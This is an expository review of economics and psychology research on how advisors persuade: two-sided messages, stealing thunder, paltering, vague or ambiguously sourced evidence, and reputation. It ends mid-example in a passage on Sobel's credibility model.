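O'Keefe's 1999 meta-analysis pooled these comparisons from many studies. *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness* (O'Keefe and Hoeken, 2021) reanalysed its 107 comparisons, which cover 20,111 participants. It expresses each difference in persuasiveness as a correlation, which is positive if the two-sided version persuaded more. The average was −0.002, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.035 to 0.030.

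The average effect was zero, but the results varied a good deal, which suggests that admissions help in some cases and hurt in others, rather than never mattering. The 95 per cent *prediction interval*, the range in which the effect in a new study would probably fall, ran from −0.277 to 0.273. If half of an audience is persuaded overall, a correlation of 0.273 means that the two-sided version persuades 64 per cent of its readers and the one-sided version 36 per cent. At −0.277, the figures are reversed.

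Other choices about how to write a message have nearly as unpredictable an effect. O'Keefe and Hoeken examined 30 of them, such as whether to use humour or tell a story, and for 28 the prediction interval included both gains and losses in persuasiveness. Specifying the conditions more closely hardly made the effects more predictable. These figures compare one version of a message with another, so a small difference does not mean that either version failed to persuade.

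Marketing researchers are more optimistic. They often cite Eisend's 2006 meta-analysis of two-sided advertising, which found that an advertisement is more credible if it concedes a flaw. O'Keefe and Hoeken left Eisend's data out of their review because the meta-analysis counted several results from the same participants as separate effects. Both bodies of work can still be right, because credibility and persuasion are different outcomes. A buyer may think a software company is more honest for conceding that its product costs more than its rivals', and still not buy it because of the price. To limit such lost sales, advertisers usually concede flaws in less important attributes and praise the important ones.

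Persuasion also depends on whether the message rebuts the opposing point. Allen, Hale and colleagues (1990), in *Testing a model of message sidedness*, compared three versions across 17 messages. Two-sided messages that rebutted the opposing point were the most persuasive, followed by one-sided messages, then two-sided messages that mentioned the point without rebutting it. An earlier meta-analysis had found the same order. In O'Keefe and Hoeken's data, two-sided messages without a rebuttal were also significantly less persuasive than one-sided ones, though the correlation was no larger than 0.05.

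A rebuttal concedes very little. Suppose the consultant says that critics expect the treatment to fail in diabetic patients, but that the largest trial found no such failure. She has admitted only that critics exist, and she has given the director another argument for the treatment. If she says only that the treatment does fail in diabetic patients, she gives him a reason to refuse it. The success of rebuttals is therefore poor evidence that admitting weaknesses persuades. On average, the messages that actually admitted a weakness did slightly worse than those that admitted none.

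### Revealing the bad news first

An advisor has more reason to admit a weakness that is about to come out anyway. Trial lawyers call it *stealing thunder* when they reveal a damaging fact about their own side before the opponent can. In a typical mock-jury experiment, students read or hear one of three versions of a trial: one without the damaging fact, one in which the prosecutor brings it up, and one in which the defence lawyer brings it up first and the prosecutor repeats it. Jurors usually hold the fact against the defendant less when the defence lawyer brings it up first than when only the prosecutor does. Because this compares admission with exposure by an opponent, it gives an advisor no reason to admit something that would have stayed hidden.

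In *Stealing thunder as a courtroom tactic revisited*, Dolnik, Case and Williams (2003) found that disclosing a damaging fact before the opponent could do so worked even if the lawyer didn't play the fact down, and whether or not the opponent mentioned it afterwards. Their mock jurors reinterpreted the evidence as less damaging, perhaps because they thought a lawyer was unlikely to volunteer something that could lose the case. Other researchers attribute the effect to greater credibility. The difference matters for trust because a juror can decide that the fact is minor without thinking any better of the lawyer.

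The effect disappeared when the opposing lawyer told the jurors that the defence had used the tactic on them. *Weathering the crisis* (2016) found something similar when organisations announced their own bad news before the media did. The announcement helped when participants were not explicitly aware that it was meant to persuade them. Kotowski, whose thesis tried to reconcile the findings on stealing thunder, describes them as commonly inconsistent.

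A juror who discounts the admission after this warning reasons much as the hospital director should when he learns that the consultant picked her trial from among forty. The damaging fact has not changed, but the juror now knows that a lawyer with a bad case might also have volunteered it.

### One flaw among two attributes

The researchers wrote the admissions in these experiments, but Farina and Leccese (2025), in *Hiding a Flaw?*, let advisors decide what to reveal. They recruited 120 students at the University of Maryland and assigned half to each of two versions of a game. In the first, the advisor saw a secret number from 1 to 5 and either showed it to the decision maker or stayed silent. The decision maker then guessed the number, earning more for an accurate guess, while the advisor earned more for a high one. In the second version, there were two independent numbers, and the advisor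 could show both, one or neither. The students kept their roles for 50 rounds, with a new, randomly drawn partner each round, and received no feedback until the end.

In theory, the second number should not have led to more disclosure. With one number, unravelling should make advisors show everything above 1. With two, there is also an equilibrium in which advisors with certain low pairs hide both numbers. In neither equilibrium should an advisor show one number and hide the other, unless the hidden one is a 1. But Farina and Leccese suspected that showing only one number would make the omission obvious. A decision maker who sees a 4 beside a blank might ask why the advisor left the other number out.

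Advisors revealed more bad news when they had two numbers. They disclosed 51 per cent of their 2s, compared with 29 per cent in the one-number game. They also disclosed 16 per cent of their 1s, compared with 6 per cent, though this difference was only marginally significant. For 1s and 2s together, disclosure doubled from 16.5 to 33.4 per cent. Disclosure of higher numbers hardly changed, so the overall rate rose from 57 to 65 per cent. Yet advisors showed only one of their two numbers in 37 per cent of rounds, and about half of the numbers they hid in those rounds were higher than 1.

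In the last 20 rounds, Farina and Leccese also asked advisors to predict what decision makers would guess about a hidden number, and paid the students for accurate predictions. The table compares these predictions with the guesses and the true number.

| Average for a hidden number | One number, hidden | Two numbers, both hidden | Two numbers, one hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess that advisors expected | 1.98 | 1.97 | 1.75 |
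| Guess that decision makers made | 2.25 | 2.56 | 2.60 |
| True value | 1.79 | 1.91 | 1.83 |

Advisors expected a report that showed only one of two numbers to arouse suspicion, but it did not. Decision makers guessed higher in the two-number game than in the one-number game, and about equally high whether the advisor had hidden one number or both. They also showed no extra suspicion when Farina and Leccese asked what they believed about the hidden numbers. Decision makers seem to have treated the two numbers as unrelated, as if a different person had decided whether to show each one. Because advisors expected suspicion, they disclosed more low numbers than was good for their earnings. In the experiment by Jin and colleagues, by contrast, advisors had judged about right how generously decision makers would guess.

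The explanation from advisors' beliefs is plausible but not fully established. Each version had only 30 advisors. Among those who reported beliefs about both kinds of report, the expected guess was only 0.1 lower when one number was showing, which is a small difference to explain a doubling of disclosure.

Decision makers in the experiment showed no sign of thinking better of a hidden attribute when the advisor admitted a weakness in the other. When she showed a 1 or a 2, they expected the hidden number to be 2.09 or 2.33 on average. When she showed a 3, 4 or 5, they expected between 2.40 and 2.66. Advisors rarely revealed only a low number, so these figures are imprecise.

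### True statements that mislead

A used car failed to start twice in the past year. When a buyer asks whether it has ever had problems, the seller truthfully replies that it drives very smoothly and started last week in freezing weather. In *Artful Paltering*, Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2017) call this *paltering*, which means actively using true statements to create a false impression. It is deception in Sobel's sense, because the seller could have given a franker answer. Unlike someone who stays silent, the seller supplies the statements that mislead the buyer.

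Rogers and colleagues surveyed 184 executives on a negotiation course at Harvard Business School. In some or most of their negotiations, 52 per cent said they paltered (misled someone with true statements), 57 per cent said they left a false belief uncorrected, and 21 per cent said they told outright lies. About a third considered their palters honest, but only 5 per cent considered their lies honest.

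The survey figures need some caution. Francesca Gino, who co-wrote the paltering paper, later faced allegations of data fabrication in other work. Many Co-Authors' *Living #49* records what her four co-authors know about the paper's data. Three stated that Gino helped to collect data for the executives' survey but for none of the experiments, and the fourth did not know. The paper's evidence on trust comes from the experiments.

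In one of them, 550 people recruited online imagined selling the car and earned a real one-dollar bonus if the sale went through. Telling the truth gave a 30 per cent chance of a sale. Some participants could palter instead, which raised the chance to 60 per cent, and 71 per cent of them did. Others could lie instead, which raised it to 80 per cent, but only 55 per cent of them did. Many people would apparently give up some expected profit to avoid saying something false, but not to avoid misleading the buyer.

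A face-to-face experiment measured the effect on the person misled. Eighty students each played a landowner negotiating with a buyer, who was played by a trained assistant. The land was worth $36–44 million for ordinary housing and more than $60 million for commercial use. The owner asked whether the buyer planned commercial development, which she did. Depending on the condition, she said so, lied that she would build housing, or paltered with the true but misleading statement "We have only ever developed residential property before." Owners then wrote down the lowest price they would accept and rated the buyer from 1 to 7, before learning her real plans and rating her again.

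| | Truth | Palter | Lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owners who believed the use would be commercial | 92% | 8% | 3% |
| Lowest price accepted ($ million) | 53.6 | 46.5 | 45.2 |
| Trust in the buyer before discovery | 4.7 | 5.1 | 4.8 |
| Change in trust after discovery | +0.6 | −1.9 | −2.2 |
| Change in willingness to negotiate with her again | −0.3 | −2.1 | −2.1 |
| Rating of her honesty after discovery | 6.0 | 3.0 | 2.3 |

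The palter worked about as well as the lie and, once discovered, hurt the buyer about as much. None of the differences between the two was statistically significant. Results were similar in an online version in which 155 people only imagined the negotiation. After learning the truth, they rated their trust at 3.5 for the truthful buyer, 2.5 for the one who paltered and 2.2 for the one who lied, and they were equally reluctant to deal again with the buyer who paltered and the one who lied.

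People who palter do not seem to expect this. In another online experiment, Rogers and colleagues had participants take one side or the other of the car sale. Sellers who had paltered rated their own ethics at 3.4 out of 7, while buyers rated them at 2.5. When 98 pairs negotiated over the land by online chat, buyers instructed to palter rated their own honesty at 5.0, but the owners rated it at 2.8 once they learned of the paltering. Speakers can still point to the accuracy of each statement after the listener feels misled. Part of the gap in the car sale may come from the instructions, in which Rogers and colleagues told buyers outright that the seller had knowingly withheld the facts and created the opposite impression. In ordinary life, someone who discovers a misleading truth often cannot tell whether the speaker meant to mislead.

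People judge their own paltering more harshly when it answers a direct question. In another experiment, participants imagined making the same true but misleading statements about the engine, either in answer to the buyer's question or after the buyer had only voiced an assumption. They rated themselves lower when the buyer had asked (2.7) than when he had not (3.4).

In the chat negotiations, paltering also carried a risk before anyone discovered it. Pairs whose buyer was told to palter failed to reach a deal 15 per cent of the time, compared with 2 per cent of pairs whose buyer was told to be honest. Among the pairs that did agree, buyers in the first group made $1.6 million more in the game's imaginary currency. Once the failed negotiations are counted, the two groups earned almost the same, $10.6 million and $10.5 million. However, a fifth of the buyers told to be honest paltered anyway,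 and when Rogers and colleagues compared pairs by what the buyer actually said, the difference in failed deals was no longer significant.

In every experiment that measured the loss of trust, the researchers revealed the truth themselves. The results therefore show how much trust an advisor loses once a palter is discovered, but her expected loss also depends on how likely discovery is. Schauer and Zeckhauser (2007), in *Paltering*, argue that discovery is often unlikely and punishment awkward, which makes paltering hard to deter. They conclude that penalties for a proven and harmful case should be at least as stiff as those for lying. The experiments also measured only what people said they would do. Nobody who learned of a palter negotiated with the same person again, so the results don't show how long the distrust lasts or how much it would harm the advisor.

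### Is an admission evidence of honesty?

By Bayes' rule, an admission of weakness should raise a decision maker's belief that an advisor is honest only if honest advisors make such admissions more often than dishonest ones. Suppose half of all consultants are honest, and that honest consultants mention a serious drawback 80 per cent of the time and dishonest ones 20 per cent of the time. A director who hears a consultant mention a drawback should then put the chance that the consultant is honest at 80 per cent. If dishonest consultants learn that admissions win trust and start making them 60 per cent of the time, that chance falls to 57 per cent. If they make them as often as honest consultants do, an admission leaves the chance at 50 per cent.

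How far they will go depends on what the admission costs them. Conceding that a good product is a little expensive costs almost nothing, so a dishonest seller can do it as readily as an honest one. Conceding that a treatment fails in most patients costs her the sale. The deception-averse advisors in the urn experiment made concessions of the second kind, showing their worst balls when the state was bad, and self-interested advisors had no reason to copy them. (Disclosing a conflict of interest is an admission about the advisor herself and raises separate problems, covered in a later section.)

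Audiences do not reliably make this distinction. *Disclosure and identification information increase the benefits of stealing thunder* (Vaughan-Johnston, Guyer and colleagues, 2024) reports six experiments about a man named Brian, who was either a politician or a doctor. In the main one, 201 Canadian students read that his team had accepted a donation from a prohibited source. They learned this from either an oversight committee or Brian himself. In some versions of his confession, he also gave his reasons for confessing, which were that he did not want to break the public's trust and that dishonesty is unjust. In others, he described the investigation that had uncovered the donation. Across the six experiments, either addition made him seem more trustworthy and credible than a confession alone, but no more expert.

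The reasons Brian gave are cheap talk. They gave readers no more information about the offence, and a politician who confessed only because a journalist was about to publish could have given the same ones. Vaughan-Johnston and colleagues present such reasons as something a person can offer when he can't or won't give details of what he did, and they would be useful for that whether or not he was honest.

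The experiment cannot settle whether the students were wrong to trust Brian more. He is a character whose offence is the same in every version, so there is no fact about his honesty to check their ratings against. The same is true of the research on two-sided messages and mock trials, where a researcher writes every version and assigns it at random. Random assignment is the right way to find out how an admission affects an audience, but it removes any connection between making an admission and being honest, and that connection determines how much trust the admission deserves.

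The land negotiation is a closer test, because the buyer's answer was either true or misleading. Telling the truth was plainly against her interest, since owners knew that commercial land was worth more. Owners who heard the truth set their lowest price about $7 million higher than those she misled. Yet before the facts came out, they trusted her no more than other owners trusted a buyer who had paltered or lied. With fewer than thirty owners in each group, the study could have missed a modest difference. The buyer was also following a script, so her candour wasn't evidence of her character. A fuller test would need advisors who differ in honesty and choose for themselves what to admit, so that the researcher could compare how much each one is trusted with how she behaves when lying would benefit her.

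## When does ambiguous evidence help the advisor?

Evidence can be ambiguous for several reasons, which affect the decision maker differently. A statement may be imprecise and cover several states at once. Its origin may be unclear, so the decision maker cannot work out how likely it was to appear in each state. Or the advisor and the decision maker may see the same facts and disagree about what they mean, as they might about the trial in the consultant's file whose patients were also taking a second drug.

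### Imprecise statements

Suppose again that the treatment has a grade from 1 to 5 and the consultant can prove it is a 2. Earlier she could show the certificate or stay silent. Now she may also state any range that contains the true grade, so she says it is "between 2 and 5".

A sceptical director takes this to mean 2, since a consultant with a 3 would have said "between 3 and 5". A naive director takes the middle of the range, 3.5. This range is the consultant's best choice with either director, because she cannot raise the bottom without lying, and lowering the top would only reduce the naive director's estimate. The sceptic would also conclude 2 if she showed the certificate, and would take silence to mean a 1.

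*Spin Doctors* (Deversi, Ispano and Schwardmann, 2021) gives everyday examples of ambiguous evidence. A college that ranks tenth calls itself a top-ten college. Researchers report "significance at the 5 percent level" when a result only just passes, and give the exact p-value when it passes easily.

A regulator might require precision, so that an advisor must either state the exact grade or say nothing. Advisors with poor grades, who would have given a vague range, then stay silent, and naive decision makers misread silence too. Sophisticated decision makers also lose a little, because they can infer the exact grade from a range but can infer only that the grade is low from silence. Deversi and colleagues nevertheless prove that in their model, where the advisor's number runs from 0 to 5, requiring precision reduces the average error whatever the share of naive decision makers. If half are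 naive, the average squared error falls from 1.15 to 0.75. If few are naive, advisors gain little from silence, so almost all of them disclose and sophisticated decision makers lose almost nothing. If many are naive, their errors make up most of the average, and precision reduces those errors.

Deversi and colleagues tested the model on 158 people in Munich, who kept the role of advisor or decision maker for 15 rounds and changed partners at random. In each round, the advisor saw a number from 0 to 5 and the decision maker guessed it. The decision maker earned more, on average, for an accurate guess, while the advisor earned more for a high one. In half of the sessions, advisors could state any range that contained the number. In the other half, they had to state the exact number or stay silent. Both players saw the true number and the guess after every round.

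| | Any true range | Exact number or silence |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds in which the advisor disclosed something | 75% | 51.5% |
| Average guess | 2.85 | 2.66 |
| Average position of the guess in the range | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| Average position of the true number in the range | 0.13 | 0.25 |

The last two rows cover only messages that left some doubt. A position of 0 means the bottom of the range and 1 means the top. Silence counts as the full range from 0 to 5.

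Advisors who could use ranges mostly behaved as the theory predicts. Those with a 3 most often said "3 to 5", although those with a 1 more often said nothing. Decision makers' guesses clustered at the bottom of the range and at its midpoint, which supports dividing them into sceptical and naive. Deversi and colleagues classed 57 per cent of decision makers as sophisticated because they chose the midpoint less than 15 per cent of the time when the advisor left them in doubt.

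The precision rule reduced the average error of naive decision makers, the people it was meant to help, by 0.25 points. The error rose by 0.14 among sophisticated decision makers and fell by only 0.06 overall, but both of these changes could be due to chance. The overall result depended heavily on a few odd choices. In 12 rounds an advisor with a 5 failed to disclose it, which produced very large errors, and 11 of those rounds were under the precision rule. When Deversi and colleagues kept only the 70 per cent of rounds in which the advisor followed the theory, the error fell by 0.16 points, which was statistically significant. They chose this restriction after seeing the data, and it could have left a different mix of numbers in each condition. But when advisors who held the same number were compared, errors were lower under the precision rule for every number from 1 to 4, by as much as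 half a point for a 2.

Decision makers' guesses also improved with experience. When advisors could use ranges, the average guess fell from 0.32 of the way up the range in the first five rounds to 0.19 in the last five. That was still too optimistic, even though decision makers had seen the truth after every round.

Requiring precision is sometimes easier than requiring disclosure, because a regulator can see that a statement is vague but often cannot tell whether a silent firm is hiding something or has nothing to report. Germany's main product tester, Stiftung Warentest, lets companies quote its summary verdicts, such as "very good", only together with the exact mark. Similarly, defendants in most American courts may refuse to testify, but if they do testify, they must answer questions on every relevant issue. In a 1942 ruling that Deversi and colleagues quote, the judge accepted a privilege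 to suppress the truth but not "a privilege to garble it". Requiring precision would do harm where the advisor, unlike those in Munich, does not know the exact number herself, because a single figure would make her evidence look more exact than it is.

### Doubting less when doubt hurts

The Munich decision makers had no reason to prefer one number to another. Hagenbach and Saucet (2022), in *Motivated Skepticism*, studied decision makers who did. They recruited 464 people, mostly students in Berlin, and gave them a test of 15 visual puzzles often used to measure intelligence. Half of the participants then became decision makers. In two of the four treatments, the number they had to guess was their own rank in the test among five people, where 1 was the best. In the other two, the rank had no meaning. Advisors saw the number but did not know what it stood for. They could state any range that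 contained it, and nobody received feedback during the ten games.

Hagenbach and Saucet also varied what the advisor wanted. Some advisors earned more when the decision maker guessed a low number (a good rank). If such an advisor said "between 1 and 3", the sceptical reading was 3, the least flattering rank in the range. Other advisors earned more for a high guess, so the sceptical reading of the same words was 1.

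The table gives the average scepticism in each treatment. A score of 1 means the decision maker chose the sceptical reading, and a score of 0 means he chose the opposite end of the range.

| | Meaningless rank | Own rank in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Scepticism implies a poor rank | 0.58 | 0.47 |
| Scepticism implies a good rank | 0.64 | 0.69 |

People were significantly less sceptical when scepticism meant accepting that they had done badly, but not significantly more sceptical when it meant that they had done well. Scepticism fell most when the sceptical reading was rank 4 or 5. Accuracy paid the same in every treatment, so being less sceptical lost people money. Compared with making the sceptical guess, decision makers lost an average of €1.35 per game when scepticism was unflattering, and €1.19 when the rank had no meaning and the advisor had the same aim. Hagenbach and Saucet (2025)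 kept both findings in the published version.

In a later draft, Hagenbach and Saucet suggest two explanations. A person may work out the sceptical answer and then dismiss it, or he may reason step by step and stop once he reaches a conclusion he likes. Honest overconfidence could also contribute. Those who thought they had done well in the test were less sceptical when scepticism was unflattering and more sceptical when it was flattering. Someone who believed that advisors chose their ranges somewhat haphazardly might reasonably rely on his own opinion of his rank, even if he had no wish to protect his feelings.

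The finding means that vagueness helps an advisor most when the decision maker wants the good news to be true. A director who has already praised the treatment in public might accept "between 2 and 5" more readily than one who has never heard of it.

### Evidence of unclear origin

A decision maker who is given a range at least knows which states are possible. He may also receive a result without knowing how it was produced, so he cannot tell how likely it would be in each state. His response then depends on his attitude to unknown odds.

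*Ambiguity aversion* is a preference for known odds over unknown ones. Suppose one urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown mix. An ambiguity-averse person would rather bet on the first urn, whether red or black wins. In the most extreme version, he judges each option by its worst case, the lowest average payoff it could have under any odds he considers possible.

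Beauchêne, Li and Li (2019) argued in *Ambiguous Persuasion* that an advisor can exploit this aversion by deliberately making the origin of her evidence unclear. Cheng (2021) explains their result in *Ambiguous Persuasion under Dynamic Consistency* with the example of a politician who wants a voter to keep the status quo instead of backing a new policy. Suppose the status quo is worth 1 to the voter. The new policy is worth 3 if it works and 0 if it fails, and both outcomes are equally likely. Without further evidence, he backs the new policy because it is worth 1.5 on average.

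If the politician commits to a pilot study with known odds, she does best with a version of the prosecutor's investigation. The study returns "success" in half of the cases where the policy works and "doubtful" in all other cases. The result is "doubtful" three times out of four. The policy then has a two-thirds chance of failing, so both options are worth 1 to the voter, who breaks ties in the politician's favour and keeps the status quo.

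Now suppose the study establishes for certain whether the policy works, but reports only the letter A or the letter B, and nobody knows which letter means success. When the voter sees an A, he judges the new policy by the worst case, in which A means failure and the policy is worth 0, so he keeps the status quo. He does the same after a B, so the politician always gets the status quo she wants.

Cheng objects that this voter acts against his own plans. Before the letter arrives, always backing the new policy is worth 1.5 to him whichever letter means success, and always keeping the status quo is worth 1. He would therefore plan to back the new policy but abandon that plan on seeing any letter, so he would do better to leave the envelope sealed. A decision maker whose later choices agree with his original plan is *dynamically consistent*.

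Cheng proves that if the decision maker is dynamically consistent and both sides judge by the worst case, the advisor gains nothing from ambiguity. The proof has two steps. Let f be the plan that is best for the voter in the worst case, given all the studies that might be producing the letters. A standard result, the minimax theorem, implies that f is also his best plan against one particular study π\* with known odds, which is either one of those studies or a mixture of them. The politician could therefore announce π\* openly and the voter would still follow f. Since she too judges by the worst case, her payoff V from the unclear study is the lowest across all the possibilities, so

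lowest V(π, f) ≤ V(π\*, f).

The advisor can always do at least as well with evidence of known origin as with ambiguous evidence. In the example, she cannot succeed more than three times out of four.

Cheng cites an experiment by Shishkin and Ortoleva that used the same kind of unlabelled message. Most participants' choices fitted dynamic consistency, which means keeping to one's plans. That counts against the larger benefit that Beauchêne, Li and Li found, though an advisor could still gain it from the minority whose choices did not fit.

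### When unclear origin helps even against a consistent decision maker

The second step of Cheng's proof requires the advisor to judge by the worst case. An advisor who is less averse to ambiguity can sometimes gain from ambiguous evidence. *Persuasion with Ambiguous Communication* (Cheng, Klibanoff and colleagues, 2024) shows when this happens if the decision maker keeps to his plan.

In their example, a regulator designs a stress test of the banks and an investor reacts to the result. The banks are equally likely to be in bad or good health. The investor can invest cautiously, invest boldly or speculate. The table gives the regulator's payoff first and the investor's second.

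| Health of the banks | Cautious | Bold | Speculate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 1, 1 | −1, −1 | −4, 2 |
| Good | 0, 0 | 2, 2 | −4, −4 |

The regulator and the investor disagree only when the banks are in bad health, because the investor then wants to speculate. He speculates if he thinks the chance that the banks are healthy is below one fifth. The regulator would like to tell him when they are healthy, but if she always did, any other message would reveal that they were not.

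The advisor's best test with known odds recommends boldness in three quarters of the cases where the banks are healthy, and caution in all other cases. After a recommendation of caution, the chance that the banks are healthy is exactly one fifth, and the investor is just willing to follow it. The advisor and the investor each get 1.25 on average.

This test is equivalent to a mixture of two others. With probability 3/4 the regulator uses a fully revealing test, which is worth 1.5 each to her and the investor if the investor follows the recommendation. With probability 1/4 she uses an empty test that always recommends caution, which is worth 0.5 to each. She would like to use the revealing test more often, but then an investor who knew the odds would speculate when told to be cautious.

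Suppose instead that the choice of test depends on something with unclear odds, such as an outside examiner's discretion. An ambiguity-averse investor guards against the worse test by acting as if it were more likely than he estimates. If his aversion halves the odds he gives to the revealing test, the regulator can raise the odds of that test from 3:1 to 6:1. The investor still acts as if they were 3:1, so he follows the recommendations. If the regulator is neutral towards ambiguity, her average payoff rises to about 1.36. The investor also gains, even after allowing for his dislike of ambiguity, because he gets the better test more often.

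For this to work, both sides must prefer the same test, assuming that the investor follows the recommendations. If he preferred the empty test, his caution would make him give more weight to the revealing one, and he would speculate sooner. Cheng and colleagues prove that an advisor can gain from ambiguity only if she can split some test whose recommendations the decision maker would follow into two tests that both sides rank in the same order. She is sure to gain if she can split her best test with known odds in this way, he is ambiguity-averse, and she is not too ambiguity-averse herself.

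Ambiguous evidence never helps the advisor if the decision maker has only two actions. For her to gain, he would have to benefit from better evidence without making the best use of it. With two actions, his only alternatives are to ignore the evidence or act against it, and neither benefits him. The prosecutor's judge can only convict or acquit, so ambiguity doesn't help the prosecutor if he keeps to his plan.

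The disagreement between these papers depends first on what the decision maker does after receiving the message, and then on how cautious the advisor is.

| Decision maker | Advisor | Can unclear origin help her? |
|---|---|---|
| Reconsiders after each message | Judges by the worst case | Yes (Beauchêne, Li and Li) |
| Keeps to his plan | Judges by the worst case | No (Cheng) |
| Keeps to his plan | Neutral or mildly averse | Sometimes, if he has at least three actions (Cheng and colleagues) |

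All three results assume that the advisor does not secretly know or control how the evidence arose. Cheng points out that if she did, the decision maker could ask which method she would have preferred. If a consultant knows where a trial came from but declines to say, the director can treat her silence as concealment.

### Disputed meaning

The consultant may be able to persuade the director even when he has all the evidence she has. Suppose they both have the full report of the trial with the second drug. She tells him that the second drug only relieves pain, so the treatment must have healed the wounds. She is telling him how to interpret the report without adding any evidence.

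Schwartzstein and Sunderam (2021), in *Using Models to Persuade*, study advisors who do this. Their decision maker starts with his own interpretation of the data, and adopts the advisor's if it explains the data better:

probability of the data under her account ≥ probability of the data under his own.

The rule resembles the way researchers choose between theories. Its weakness is that the advisor can look at the data before she makes up her account.

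For example, a salesman pitches an investment fund to an investor. Over ten years, the fund lagged the market in years 1, 2, 4, 5 and 10 and beat it in the other five. Everyone knows that the fund changed managers once between the end of year 2 and the end of year 8, but only people at the fund know when. The investor thinks that both managers were equally good and had an even chance of beating the market each year. If so, the probability of this exact record is 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.001.

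The saleswoman says that the new manager arrived after year 5. The old one beat the market once in five years and the new one four times in five, so she puts their yearly chances at 20 and 80 per cent. The probability of the record is now

(0.2 × 0.8⁴) × (0.8⁴ × 0.2) = 0.0067,

almost seven times as high as under the investor's account. He adopts hers and expects the fund to have an 80 per cent chance next year, even if his own account was true.

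She can push further, at a price:

| Chance she claims for next year | Fit of her account, compared with his own |
|---|---|
| 80% | 6.9 times as good |
| 95% | 3.4 times as good |
| 99% | 0.8 times as good |

The decision maker would accept a claim of 95 per cent and reject one of 99. The date the advisor gives for the change of manager also matters, although he cares only about next year. If she said the new manager arrived after year 2, a claim of 95 per cent would fit the evidence at best a tenth as well as his own account, because the new manager would be responsible for three bad years.

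An investor who reasoned correctly would consider every possible date, not just the one the advisor offered. If he thought all seven dates equally likely, and any chance of success equally likely for each manager, he would put the chance of success next year at 64 per cent. Her pitch would not change this figure, because she knows nothing about the fund that he does not.

Schwartzstein and Sunderam find that a decision maker who already knows the true account can be most misled when that account fits the data poorly. Random events produce messy data, and an advisor can usually find an explanation that fits the data better than the true one does, so Schwartzstein and Sunderam conclude that decision makers often accept a wrong account.

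Competition between advisors does not necessarily bring the decision maker closer to the truth. Suppose two advisors offer an investor competing explanations of a fund's record. Each advisor's explanation has to fit the record better than the other's, and the explanations that fit best make the record look almost inevitable. If the fund would have had this record whether it was good or bad, the investor can't use the record to judge its quality, and he returns to what he believed before he saw it.

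### Testing how far a good fit persuades

Barron and Fries (2024), in *Narrative Persuasion*, tested these ideas online with records like the fund's. Each record showed whether an invented company had succeeded or failed in each of ten years. The company had changed its chief executive once. The advisor told the investor when the change happened and how likely success was under each executive, but was allowed to lie. The investor then estimated the company's current chance of success. A third of the advisors earned more if the estimate was high, a third if it was low and a third if it was accurate. Investors knew these proportions but not which kind of advisor they had.

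In one treatment, with 360 participants, advisors knew the true figures. In another, with a further 360, advisors knew only the record that investors could see, and investors knew this. Investors' estimates moved towards what the advisor wanted in both treatments. The second result is more telling because an investor who reasons correctly has nothing to learn from such an advisor. But the calculations are hard in practice, and an investor who could not do them might sensibly give some weight to the advice of someone who had a one-in-three chance of being paid for accuracy.

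Advisors adjusted the rest of the story to support their claims. Those who wanted a high estimate praised the current executive and criticized the previous one, and those who wanted a low estimate did the reverse.

The group of 360 whose advisors had no private knowledge then played five more rounds, in which each investor chose between an account from the human advisor and one from a computer, without knowing which was which. In the first of these rounds, the computer always gave the true account. Investors chose the human advisor's account 49 per cent of the time, so on average they could not tell the true account from an invented one. Choosing the human advisor's account sometimes did them little harm, because a third of the human advisors were trying to be accurate.

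In the other four rounds, the computer always stated the true current chance, but Barron and Fries varied the date and the previous executive's chance in its account. Sometimes these fitted the record as well as possible, and sometimes the computer picked them at random. A good fit made investors 7.8 percentage points less likely to choose the human advisor's account. The current chance, which was what mattered to investors, was the same in both cases, so the difference came only from the other two details. This is the clearest evidence for the rule of Schwartzstein and Sunderam, though 7.8 points is a modest effect for a rule that is supposed to determine which account investors choose. Investors evidently made many errors in applying it, or used other rules as well.

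The human advisors saw the computer's account before they wrote their own. When it fitted better, they also sent better-fitting accounts and made less biased claims. Competition did restrain them here, but the computer always told the truth about the current chance, and a rival salesman might not.

Barron and Fries also tried three ways to protect investors whose advisors knew the true figures, but none brought the average investor closer to the truth. One was to tell the investor what the advisor was paid for, and another was to have him make his own estimate before hearing the advisor's.

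### What ambiguity does to trust

Trust can mean reliance on an advisor's statement or belief in her honesty, and an imprecise statement can weaken the belief without reducing the reliance. A sceptical director who hears "between 2 and 5" concludes that the grade is 2, so he relies on the statement as much as he would on the certificate. But he may think less of the consultant, because if honest consultants always give the exact grade, he can infer from the range that she is not honest. A naive director relies on the range too much and has no reason to doubt her.

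When the origin of the evidence is unclear, the politician benefits because the voter stops relying on the study altogether. He may do this without thinking her dishonest, since she doesn't know what the letters mean either. His mistake is to drop his plan, not to take the evidence at face value. A naive voter who assumed that A meant success would back the new policy after every A, and the politician would keep the status quo only half the time, less often than with a study of known odds. In the stress-test example, by contrast, the investor relies on the regulator's recommendations, and both gain.

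When the dispute is about what the evidence means, a sophisticated decision maker ignores the interpretation of an advisor who knows nothing he doesn't, however honest he thinks she is. A decision maker who follows Schwartzstein and Sunderam's rule also disregards her honesty, because he judges her story only by how well it fits the data. He will accept a story that fits well even if he distrusts the advisor, and reject one that fits badly even if it is true and he has always believed her.

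## Does caring about future trust make an advisor honest?

A consultant who meets the director only once loses nothing if he later finds out how she chose her evidence. If she instead advises him every year, and he learns after each decision how the treatment turned out, her reputation determines how closely he follows her advice the next year. That gives her a reason to be accurate even when the truth does not suit her. Most models of this situation use cheap talk, so the advisor can lie outright, but similar problems arise when she can only withhold evidence.

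### Honest until the stakes rise

Sobel (1985), in *A Theory of Credibility*, studies a decision maker who does not know his advisor's motives. The advisor may be a friend, who shares his goals, or an enemy, who wants the opposite. She becomes credible by repeatedly giving him accurate and valuable information, and Sobel describes when she gains by exploiting that credibility.

In a two-round example, the decision maker chooses between two treatments in each round. Each treatment is equally likely to be the better one, and only the advisor knows which it is. The decision maker loses 1 if he chooses wrongly in the first round and 10 if he chooses wrongly in the second. At the start, he believes there is a 60 per cent chance that the advisor is a friend, who always tells the truth, and a 40 per cent chance that she is an enemy, who gains whatever he loses.

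In the second round an enemy has no future to protect, so she lies. He follows her advice anyway, because it is right 60 per cent of the time, and she gains 10. In the first round she therefore compares two plans:

- If she tells the truth, she gains nothing now and 10 later.
- If she lies, she gains 1 now, but he learns that she is an enemy. In the second round he ignores her and guesses. He is wrong half the time, so she gains 5 on average, or 6 in total.

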